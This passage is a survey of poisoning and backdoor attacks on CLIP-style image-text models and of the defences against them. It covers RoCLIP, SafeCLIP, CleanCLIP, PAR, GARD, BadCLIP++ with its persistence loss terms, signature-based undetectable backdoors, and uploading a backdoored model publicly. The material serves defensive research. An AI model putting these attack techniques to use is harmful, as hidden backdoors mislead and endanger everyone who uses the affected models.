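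RoCLIP's larger drawback is lower accuracy. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6 to 6.6 percent, although a new classifier trained on RoCLIP's embeddings did slightly better than one trained on ordinary CLIP embeddings. Heavier poisoning requires matching in every second pass. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) reports 5.8 percent accuracy with this setting on the full CC3M, compared with 19.4 percent for ordinary training. RoCLIP had half as many passes, which may explain part of the gap, but the shorter training is part of the defence because more passes let more attacks succeed.

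### SafeCLIP

The same team designed SafeCLIP to avoid this loss. It tries to keep planted pairs out of ordinary contrastive training from the start:

1. The two encoders train separately for five passes. The image encoder learns to place similar images together, and the text encoder does the same for captions. A photograph of a cat moves towards other cats and has no contact with its planted caption about basketball.
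2. The model makes one pass with the usual contrastive loss, but with adjustments about a hundredth of the normal size. This loosely connects groups of images with groups of captions.
3. SafeCLIP fits two bell curves to the image-text similarities. A pair is "safe" if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 90 percent, and "risky" otherwise.
4. Contrastive training continues on the safe pairs only, while the risky images and captions keep training their own encoders separately. After each pass, SafeCLIP sorts the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1 percent of the dataset.

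The second step has to be brief. In one test, adding a second gentle pass raised the share of planted pairs that entered the safe set from 0.09 to 6.8 percent. With one such pass on a million CC3M pairs, the first safe set contained 11.4 percent of the data and, on average, less than one of about 500 planted pairs.

On the full CC3M, SafeCLIP stopped targeted poisoning of all 16 photographs. Four backdoors that worked on 58 to 100 percent of images without SafeCLIP worked on at most 0.3 percent with it. ImageNet accuracy was 18.2 percent, only 1.2 points below ordinary training. Besides the warm-up, the main addition to training time is the repeated sorting, which takes about a tenth as long as a training pass.

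SafeCLIP's sorting shares a weakness with similarity filters, since it relies on planted captions fitting their images badly. It also becomes less efficient under heavy poisoning. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) says that at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, SafeCLIP classifies more than 70 percent of the clean pairs as risky. In the paper's tests on a million CC3M pairs at that rate, targeted poisoning still succeeded 6 percent of the time against SafeCLIP and 56 percent against RoCLIP.

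Zhang, Gao and colleagues' own method, OTCCLIP, replaces captions as RoCLIP does, but it compares regions of the image with individual words instead of comparing two whole embeddings. This comparison requires extra computation, which they say could limit its use on large datasets. OTCCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning to zero, with an ImageNet accuracy of 10.5 percent. They list 6.6 percent accuracy for RoCLIP, but all their RoCLIP accuracy figures match those in the original RoCLIP paper, so those figures probably don't come from the more heavily poisoned model.

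### CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP, by Bansal and colleagues, repairs a model that has already learned a backdoor. It fine-tunes the model on 100,000 trusted image-caption pairs with two losses. One is the usual contrastive loss between images and captions, and the other trains each encoder separately by pulling an image towards an altered copy of itself and a caption towards a reworded copy.

The table shows why it needs both. The model had learned a patch backdoor from 1,500 planted pairs in CC3M.

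| Loss used for fine-tuning | ImageNet accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 19.1% | 99.9% |
| Image-caption loss only | 18.5% | 99.8% |
| Separate losses only | 13.1% | 0.9% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.1% | 10.5% |

Training on images and text separately breaks the link between the trigger and the word "banana", but on its own it also damages the correct links between images and text. The contrastive loss preserves them. Against three other backdoors, CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate to between 0.1 and 11 percent.

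The repair worked better when there were fewer planted pairs. A backdoor from 75 pairs worked on 95 percent of images before the repair and 2 percent after it. Carlini and Terzis achieved only 50 percent with 300 pairs, perhaps because Bansal and colleagues used captions that match the label texts, such as "a photo of a banana", and trained for 64 passes instead of 30.

When a model was trained with the two losses from the start on poisoned data, the patch still worked 91 percent of the time. CleanCLIP therefore depends on the trusted pairs as well as the losses.

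### ToxicTextCLIP against all three

Yao and colleagues tested ToxicTextCLIP's fluent false captions against RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP on a million CC3M pairs. For the two backdoors, the table shows how often a search containing the trigger returned a picture of the attacker's chosen class as the first result.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen photograph | 95.8% | 70.8% | 64.2% | 75.0% |
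| Backdoor, trigger sentence | 98.7% | 91.2% | 61.0% | 86.6% |
| Backdoor, rare trigger word | 92.7% | 48.2% | 29.7% | 90.7% |

SafeCLIP did best on all three, but the attacker still got the chosen label for about 15 of 24 photographs. An older attack that copied existing captions also did better than expected from the original papers, with success rates of 25 percent against SafeCLIP, 33 percent against RoCLIP and 46 percent against CleanCLIP.

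Some of the difference may come from the set-up. Yao and colleagues trained for 10 passes, while SafeCLIP's designers used 48. Yao and colleagues also don't report how accurate the protected models were, so stricter settings might have stopped more attacks but lowered accuracy more.

The type of attack probably mattered too. The original tests used triggers in images, which cropping and colour changes can disrupt, but those changes don't affect a trigger sentence. CleanCLIP's original tests also included no targeted poisoning. Its 75 percent in the table suggests that fine-tuning on other images does little to correct the model's error on one photograph.

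### Where CleanCLIP fails against image triggers

CleanCLIP can also fail against the kind of backdoor it was designed to remove. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, trained poisoned models on CC3M and on a set of six million image-text pairs. They trained some models with only the contrastive loss and others with additional separate losses for images and captions, which improve accuracy. CleanCLIP removed the backdoor from the first group, but even with extensive tuning it could not remove it from the second without a large loss of accuracy. This is probably because the second group had learned the backdoor under the same losses that CleanCLIP applies, so applying them again changed little.

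How well CleanCLIP works also depends on the trigger. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) replaced the usual patch of random noise with one of coloured stripes. After CleanCLIP, the noise patch still worked on 14.5 percent of images and the striped patch on 62 percent. Giving more weight to the separate losses did not help. Singh and colleagues suggest that CleanCLIP works best on triggers similar to its random image changes, which resemble noise but not stripes. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot choose suitable changes in advance.

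Their method, PAR, does not rely on such changes. It pushes the model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned model until they are a set distance apart, while the usual contrastive loss restores the correct links between images and text. PAR reduced the success rate of the striped patch to 42 percent, with the same accuracy as CleanCLIP (53.0 percent, down from 57.6). Pushing the embeddings further apart can remove more of the backdoor, but it also lowers accuracy further.

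### GARD

A newer repair method searches for weaknesses in the model instead of relying on random changes. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, start with trusted images and find two altered versions of each that shift its embedding as far as possible. One version has small changes across the whole picture, and the other has a 32-by-32-pixel patch in the centre. Fine-tuning then pulls both back towards the embedding of the original image:

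$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.8\,[1-\cos(u_g,u)] + 0.8\,[1-\cos(u_p,u)]$$

Here $u$ is the embedding of the original image, $u_g$ is the embedding of the version changed everywhere, and $u_p$ is the embedding of the version with the patch. The original's embedding is a fixed reference. The first term preserves the link between images and text. The search and the fine-tuning alternate throughout the repair.

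The search can work without finding the attacker's trigger, as long as it finds changes that affect the model in a similar way. GARD uses both a patch in the centre of the picture and changes across the whole picture, because which works better depends on the trigger. In one test model, the backdoor had a 16-by-16 trigger in the bottom right corner. The larger central patch raised the probability of the attacker's label by 3.4 percentage points, while changes across the whole picture raised it by only 0.1. For a trigger spread over the whole image, the patch raised it by 0.03 points and the wider changes by 30.6.

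Wang and colleagues tested six backdoors on two image encoders. GARD reduced attack success to below 1 percent in all 12 cases. The table gives the results for three of the backdoors on the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

| Method | Trusted data | Patch | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 pairs | 31.5% | 77.5% | 18.4% |
| PAR | 500,000 pairs | 41.2% | 19.6% | 11.8% |
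| GARD | 20,000 images | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

BadCLIP uses a small optimised patch, while BadVision spreads its trigger over the whole picture and requires the attacker to control the training run. GARD took 43 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 215 minutes for CleanCLIP.

ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points on the transformer and 6.2 on a ResNet-50, and rose slightly in two cases. This test favoured GARD because its trusted images also came from ImageNet and were captioned with ImageNet's category names. In a separate test of image-text search, with trusted pairs from CC3M, accuracy fell by 2 to 8 points and the attack success rate was at most 2.6 percent.

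The results are strong evidence that GARD works against backdoors with image triggers, but they don't cover the other attacks that CleanCLIP failed to stop. GARD alters only images, so it may miss a backdoor whose trigger is in the text. Wang and colleagues also didn't test targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger. The poisoned models started from OpenAI's CLIP and learned the backdoor later, so the results may differ for a model trained from scratch on a poisoned CC3M.

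### Finding trusted pairs

CleanCLIP, PAR and GARD all assume that the developer has data free of planted pairs. In the original CleanCLIP experiments, the trusted pairs came from CC3M itself. Bansal and colleagues assumed that the copy they downloaded in January 2022 was clean, so the only planted pairs they had to exclude were their own. A developer who suspects the whole dataset cannot select trusted pairs from it this way.

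A small trusted set is much easier to obtain than a clean copy of CC3M, but it can't be too small. With CleanCLIP, the patch backdoor still worked on 53 percent of images after fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs, and on 10 percent after 100,000. GARD reduced BadVision's success rate to 88 percent with 1,000 images, 16 percent with 10,000 and below 1 percent with 20,000. But when Wang and colleagues gave the older methods, CleanCLIP and PAR, the same 20,000 images, the patch still worked more than 97 percent of the time.

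Assuming a random sample is clean would be risky. When Wang and colleagues added one planted image to GARD's 20,000, BadCLIP's success rate after the repair rose from 0.8 to 19 percent. Two planted images raised it to 69 percent, and 20 raised it to 99 percent. If 300 of CC3M's 3.3 million pairs are planted, a random sample of 20,000 has an 84 percent chance of containing at least one planted pair.

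The next table shows how many planted pairs a random sample would contain on average in that case, and how long a person would need to check the sample at ten seconds a pair.

| Size of trusted set | Method that used it | Planted pairs expected | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | GARD | 1.8 | 56 |
| 100,000 | CleanCLIP, originally | 9 | 280 |
| 250,000 | PAR, originally | 23 | 690 |
| 500,000 | CleanCLIP and PAR, in the GARD tests | 45 | 1,390 |

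Other methods may be less sensitive than GARD to planted data in the trusted set. Singh and colleagues report that PAR still works when a small amount remains. Verma and colleagues found the same for CleanCLIP, but only on models trained with the contrastive loss alone.

Checking 20,000 pairs by hand is realistic, at about a week and a half of full-time work. It would catch false captions and visible patches but could miss a faint trigger in a picture whose caption is true.

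Another option is to use a dataset that people have already labelled, as GARD does with ImageNet. Bansal and colleagues tried CleanCLIP with 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO, whose captions people wrote specifically for the dataset. The average success rate of four backdoor attacks fell from 96 to 10 percent, but ImageNet accuracy also fell from 19 to 15 percent, probably because MSCOCO differs from CC3M.

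SafeCLIP's first safe set might also serve as a source, since it contained almost no planted pairs in the targeted poisoning test. It would be less reliable against attacks that use true captions. In a test of one such attack, a clean-label backdoor, 5.5 percent of the planted images (about 80 of 1,500) entered the safe set.

Finally, a developer can generate the trusted data. Singh and colleagues repaired a ViT-B/32 model using captioned pictures from an image generator. With 250,000 of these pairs, the striped patch worked on 16 percent of images, compared with 50 percent after a repair with the same number of CC3M pairs. With 500,000, it worked on 4 percent. ImageNet accuracy was 50 percent with the smaller synthetic set and 48 percent with the larger, compared with 54 percent with CC3M. The developer also has to trust the generator, which was probably trained on web images too. But planted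 pairs in its training data would matter only if they made it reproduce the trigger or draw the wrong subject.

### Outvoting the planted pairs

Training models on separate parts of the dataset and taking a majority vote of their predictions needs no trusted data. But outvoting 300 planted pairs in CC3M takes 601 models, each trained on only about 5,500 pairs. In the SafeCLIP experiments, ordinary training reached 19.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet with the full CC3M and 9.6 percent with a million pairs. A model trained on 5,500 pairs would probably be close to useless.

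Weak models also disagree, which reduces the protection. If the correct label gets 250 of the 601 votes and the runner-up gets 150, the lead is only 100 votes, and the guarantee covers at most 49 planted pairs instead of 300.

Filtering first could reduce the number of models needed. If a filter removed 297 of the 300 planted pairs, seven models in full agreement would be enough to withstand the remaining three. But the guarantee would then hold only if the filter left no more than three, which the developer cannot verify.

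Voting also protects only the choice of a label, but many systems, such as image generators and search engines, use CLIP for its embeddings. Separately trained models place the same image at unrelated positions, so voting can't produce a single embedding for these systems to use.

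## How controlling the training run differs

A developer who trains on suspect data can still decide how to filter it and how to train, but someone who downloads a finished model or pays a company to train one gives up both decisions. An attacker who controls the training run trains or alters a model to include a backdoor, then hands it over to the user.

### What control of training adds

An attacker who controls the training run can do everything a data-only attacker can, but doesn't have to get the planted pairs past a filter, and nobody else sees how many there are. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder could poison the entire training set, so a defence that works at poisoning rates of 5 percent or less may fail.

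An attacker who controls the training run also chooses the loss, so they can add a term that directly rewards the backdoor rather than hoping that ordinary training on poisoned data will produce it.

As a third advantage, an attacker who runs the training can test the backdoor before anyone else sees the model, and try again if it fails. This matters because small design choices can ruin an attack. When Liang and colleagues compared six ways of working the target into a caption, attack success ranged from 0.03 to 91.8 percent. A data-only attacker can run trials on a stand-in model, but learns whether the victim's model has the backdoor only after that model is released, if at all.

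The same testing helps the attacker make the backdoor survive fine-tuning. Users often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, which can weaken a backdoor. The attacker can fine-tune a copy on clean data, check whether the trigger still works, and adjust the training until it does.

### BadCLIP++ with and without training control

BadCLIP++, which Liang and colleagues published in February 2026, allows a direct comparison because its second stage is optional. The first stage needs only data: the trigger designed on a public CLIP model, the blended captions and the 1,500 altered pairs out of 500,000. The attacker picks the pairs whose new captions, as a group, best match the target, "banana".

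In the optional second stage, the attacker runs the training and adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+0.008\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\cos(u_i,v_i)\right]+0.1\sum_k F_k(\theta_k-\theta_{0,k})^2$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the image and text embeddings of the $i$-th of $n$ planted pairs. The first extra term pulls each planted image towards its caption. In the second, $\theta_k$ is one of the model's parameters, $\theta_{0,k}$ is its value before the attack, and $F_k$ estimates how much the model's normal abilities depend on it. This term penalises changes to important parameters, so the model stays close to the original and keeps its accuracy.

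The table shows how often the trigger worked as Liang and colleagues added one component at a time. The last two columns show how often it worked after an attempt to repair the model with 100,000 clean pairs, using either ordinary fine-tuning or CleanCLIP.

| Version of the attack | No repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, with captions replaced outright | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% |
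| Blended captions instead | 63.2% | 51.4% | 24.0% |
| Trigger images moved near the target class | 84.3% | 81.8% | 55.1% |
| Trigger images also packed close together | 91.8% | 89.6% | 66.2% |
| Best pairs selected (full data-only attack) | 98.9% | 93.4% | 81.1% |
| First extra loss term added | 99.99% | 97.3% | 99.98% |
| Both extra terms (full training control) | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

In this experiment, controlling the training run mainly helps the backdoor survive repair. Before any repair, it raises the attack's success rate by only about one percentage point. After CleanCLIP, the data-only backdoor fails on 19 percent of images, while the version with training control fails on 0.02 percent.

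The table also shows that blending the captions to make them harder to detect lowered the data-only attack's success rate by 36 points, which the attacker recovered only by designing the trigger and selecting the pairs carefully. An outsider who cannot choose freely among all 500,000 pairs would probably do no better than the version without selection, which worked on 66 percent of images after CleanCLIP.

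Liang and colleagues explain the persistence with a bound on how much one step of clean fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor:

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\le-\eta\,(g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{ft}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\eta^2\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{bd}}$ is the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger works well, and $\Delta L_{\text{bd}}$ is its change after the step. $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{ft}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the fine-tuning loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\kappa$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the backdoor's loss.

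If the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative, and a small enough step on clean data preserves or strengthens the backdoor. The data stage encourages this alignment by placing trigger images near real bananas, so training that improves the model on bananas also preserves the trigger. The training stage keeps $\kappa$ small, which allows larger steps before the second term outweighs the first.

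The bound holds only near the poisoned model and for small steps. The victim chooses the step size and the loss, so the bound does not cover a repair that moves the model further or deliberately searches for trigger-like patterns. Controlling the training also does not guarantee that an attacker's backdoor will persist. GARD, for example, almost completely removed BadVision, another backdoor that requires control of training.

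### The 99.99 percent result

The best-known figure for BadCLIP++, 99.99 percent, comes from an easier setting than the early CC3M experiments. The attack poisoned 0.3 percent of the training pairs, thirty times the 0.01 percent that Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor, although it planted only five times as many pairs (1,500 instead of 300). It also used both extra loss terms.

The model also starts from OpenAI's CLIP, so it can recognise bananas before training on any planted pairs. The result is good evidence about poisoned fine-tuning, but weak evidence about how 300 planted pairs in CC3M would affect a model trained from scratch.

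The poisoning rate may also matter. Liang and colleagues separately tested the trigger as a watermark, a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copied model. With both extra terms switched on, detection fell from 98.5 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent to 90.3 percent at 0.2 percent.

Liang and colleagues also state that attack success stays above 99.90 percent under nineteen defences, but their detailed results contradict this. Attack success was 96.3 percent after CleanerCLIP, an extension of CleanCLIP, 97.1 percent with RoCLIP and only 0.4 percent with SafeCLIP. They dismiss SafeCLIP because ImageNet accuracy fell to 15 percent. However, SafeCLIP's designers reached only 18 percent when training from scratch on CC3M, so the low accuracy may be due more to the set-up than to the defence. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP can protect only a victim who runs the training, since an attacker who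 runs it would leave them out.

### Other tests of both kinds of access

In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) attacked two models that generate both text and images, Liquid and JanusPro. In the data-only version, they planted 100 examples among 10,000 and fine-tuned for five passes. In the version with training control, they used a clean copy of the model as a teacher. They trained the attacked model to respond to a prompt containing the trigger as the teacher responds to a prompt that openly asks for the target.

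The table gives the results for the rainbow flag, the only target used in both versions. For the first two rows, human raters judged whether the flag was clearly visible. For the third, software checked whether the model produced both the flag and the attacker's text.

| Attack | Liquid, data only | Liquid, training control | JanusPro, data only | JanusPro, training control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
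| Look-alike letter as trigger | 72.1% | 83.0% | 69.5% | 31.4% |
| "Proud" as trigger | 67.7% | 66.8% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| "Proud" as trigger, image and text | 48.4% | 57.8% | 90.3% | 35.0% |

On JanusPro, the data-only attack did much better than the teacher-based attack. The data-only attack trained on edited pictures of the flag, while the teacher-based attack used no outside pictures and made only one pass. An attacker who controls the training could also use the planted examples, so having less access doesn't make an attacker stronger, but the results show that extra access helps only if the attacker uses it well.

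*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of attack, which makes a model reveal a secret from someone else's training records, such as a social security number. An attacker who controls the loss trains the model to assign low probability to similar but false numbers. When the model later trains on the real record, it has to memorise the true number as an exception. An attacker who can only add data instead uses a stand-in model of the same architecture to design false records, so that ordinary training on them has nearly the same effect.

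When the attacker controlled the loss, the attack extracted up to 100 percent of the secrets from language models and 90 percent from models that also process images. When the attacker controlled only the data, the figures were 86 and 83 percent. The data-only attack was also hard to tune. In a test on one secret, planting 100 records raised the model's probability of producing it to 0.44, but 50 records raised it only to 0.09, and 500 or more weakened the attack. An attacker who cannot watch the training could easily plant the wrong number.

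These models learn differently from CLIP, so the percentages don't apply to it. But all three studies found that poisoning the data alone can produce a strong attack. Controlling training as well made the attack more reliable in one study and more persistent in another, and in the third its effect depended on the model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who controls the training run can also hide a backdoor in ways that an attacker who controls only the data probably can't. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank wants to know whether its classifier has such a backdoor.

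Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. A test $D$ examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right|$$

is negligible. Any such test would then flag honest classifiers almost exactly as often as backdoored ones.

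The first construction works for any classifier but assumes that the bank can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, the bank cannot find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. Seeing examples of the trigger doesn't help an outsider make new ones. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the proof requires only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

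The second construction remains undetectable even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. But the proof covers only two simple types of model, and for each it assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. For random Fourier features, the problem is finding hidden structure in noisy data, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For networks with one hidden layer of random weights, it is sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a weak pattern that affects only a few of many variables.

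The second proof does not cover CLIP, which has many layers and learns its weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, because the bank's task is to tell altered weights from that distribution. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to much more general networks by scrambling the model's code so thoroughly that nobody can find the backdoor. However, the scrambling technique, indistinguishability obfuscation, is still impractical.

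The first construction is therefore more relevant to CLIP. It matters most to people who use a model through an online service, because someone who has the weights could search them for the part that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a backdoor made by poisoning data would not be undetectable in their sense, because existing tests can find the statistical traces that planted examples leave in a model. They do not prove this, but it suggests that a victim of data poisoning has a better chance of discovering the attack than a victim whose attacker controls the training run.

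They also discuss remedies that don't require detection:

- **Proof of honest training.** The company could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training method, as long as it could not choose the random numbers. This doesn't help a client who also relies on the company to choose the method.
- **Further training.** The client could fine-tune the model, but the signature backdoor can survive this. Whether the second type can survive it was an open question.
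- **Noise.** The client could add random noise to every input to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the client knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can design around it.

### What each defender can do

A developer who suspects planted image-text pairs has the dataset, the training code and the finished model, and can try a defence at every stage. Seven of the nineteen defences that Liang and colleagues tested work on the training data or the training process, so someone with only the model's weights cannot use them. Of the other twelve, four repair the model with clean data, three scan it for signs of a backdoor, and five inspect each input when someone uses the model.

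Braun and colleagues describe a defence that users can apply only if they, rather than the attacker, run the training. The attack it counters, which targets both text and images, uses the same planted picture both as the response to a trigger and as the cue for a malicious text. The defence trains the model on each pair in both directions, which makes these two associations conflict. On Liquid, it reduced the joint success of one data-only attack from 57 to 2 percent, but it does not remove backdoors that affect only images or only text.

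Having the data also seems to make detection easier. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the outlier detector DAO found 68 percent of the BadCLIP++ pairs and a filter based on a vision-language model found 58 percent, although a third filter found almost none. Three scanners that examined finished models detected the BadCLIP++ backdoor only 10 to 30 percent of the time, and two of them also flagged 10 percent of clean models. The scanners' rates are not directly comparable with the filters' because they count models rather than pairs. Even removing 68 percent of 1,500 planted pairs would leave 480 in the dataset.

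The developer's main disadvantage is the lack of a trusted copy of the dataset. If nobody knows which version of CC3M was clean, the developer can't go back to it. A user who doubts a downloaded model can choose another, such as OpenAI's original CLIP. Replacing a dataset helps less, because the new one probably comes from the same web.

Some users don't have the weights because they reach the model through an online service. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces a defence for them called CLIPGuard. It covers one part of an image at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. If a small area has an unusually large effect, CLIPGuard replaces it with plausible background. In the best case, this reduced attack success to 1.05 percent. The test models had learned their backdoors from data in which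 10 percent of the images were poisoned. CLIPGuard looks for a trigger in one area of an image, so it would probably miss one spread over the whole image. It also cannot stop targeted poisoning.

Planted pairs can also affect people who never download the dataset. If an honest developer trains on them and publishes the model, its users get the backdoor too. Huang and colleagues believe the accidental birthday-cake backdoor reached a public model this way, though the evidence is uncertain.

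### Which attack is more realistic

Liang and colleagues call the data-only attack "more realistic" because open models often depend on huge datasets that are hard to clean. Al Mamun and colleagues agree, arguing that most attackers can contribute data but have no access to training. This is convincing when the target is a company that trains its own models, because an attacker would have to break in or work there to control the training.

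But the second attack in BadCLIP++ needs no break-in, because the attacker fine-tunes a public CLIP model and uploads the result under any name. This takes an account on a site such as Hugging Face and enough computing power for ten passes over 500,000 pairs, which a small research group could afford. The attacker doesn't need to get past a crawler's filters or buy expired domains, and can confirm that the backdoor works before uploading the model.

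For an attacker who controls the training run, the difficult part is persuading people to use the model. An attacker who buys a domain listed in CC3M benefits from the dataset's reputation and existing users, whereas a model from an unknown account starts with no users. Braun and colleagues point out that the cost of training leads many developers to adopt public models, but those developers may not choose an unfamiliar one.

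Some attackers who control only the data, like those who upload a model, need someone to choose their upload. In *CBV* (2026), the attacker publishes an entire poisoned dataset on a public repository, which is about as easy as uploading a model.

Liang and colleagues' reason is also incomplete. A dataset that is hard to clean helps an attacker only after the poisoned pairs are in it, and their experiments don't cover how to get them in. A published model can be at least as hard to inspect. Planting data is therefore the more realistic way to reach developers who train on web data themselves, while publishing a model is the more direct way to reach people who download one.

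The table compares an attacker who plants pairs in an existing dataset with one who publishes a backdoored model.

| | Planting pairs | Publishing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Part of the training data | Data, loss and weights |
| Knowledge | Public data and stand-in models, but usually not the victim's training settings | Everything about the model up to its release, but not how users will fine-tune it |
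| Reach | Everyone who trains on the affected data, and users of the resulting models | Everyone who downloads the model or uses a system built on it |
| Persistence | 81% success after CleanCLIP in BadCLIP++ | 99.98% in the same test |
| Evidence left | The planted pairs, if someone saved a copy, and the websites that hosted them | The weights and the uploader's account, while the training data stay with the attacker |
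| Remedy | Filter the data, train more robustly, or repair the model with trusted pairs | Refuse the model, repair it with trusted data, or check inputs during use |
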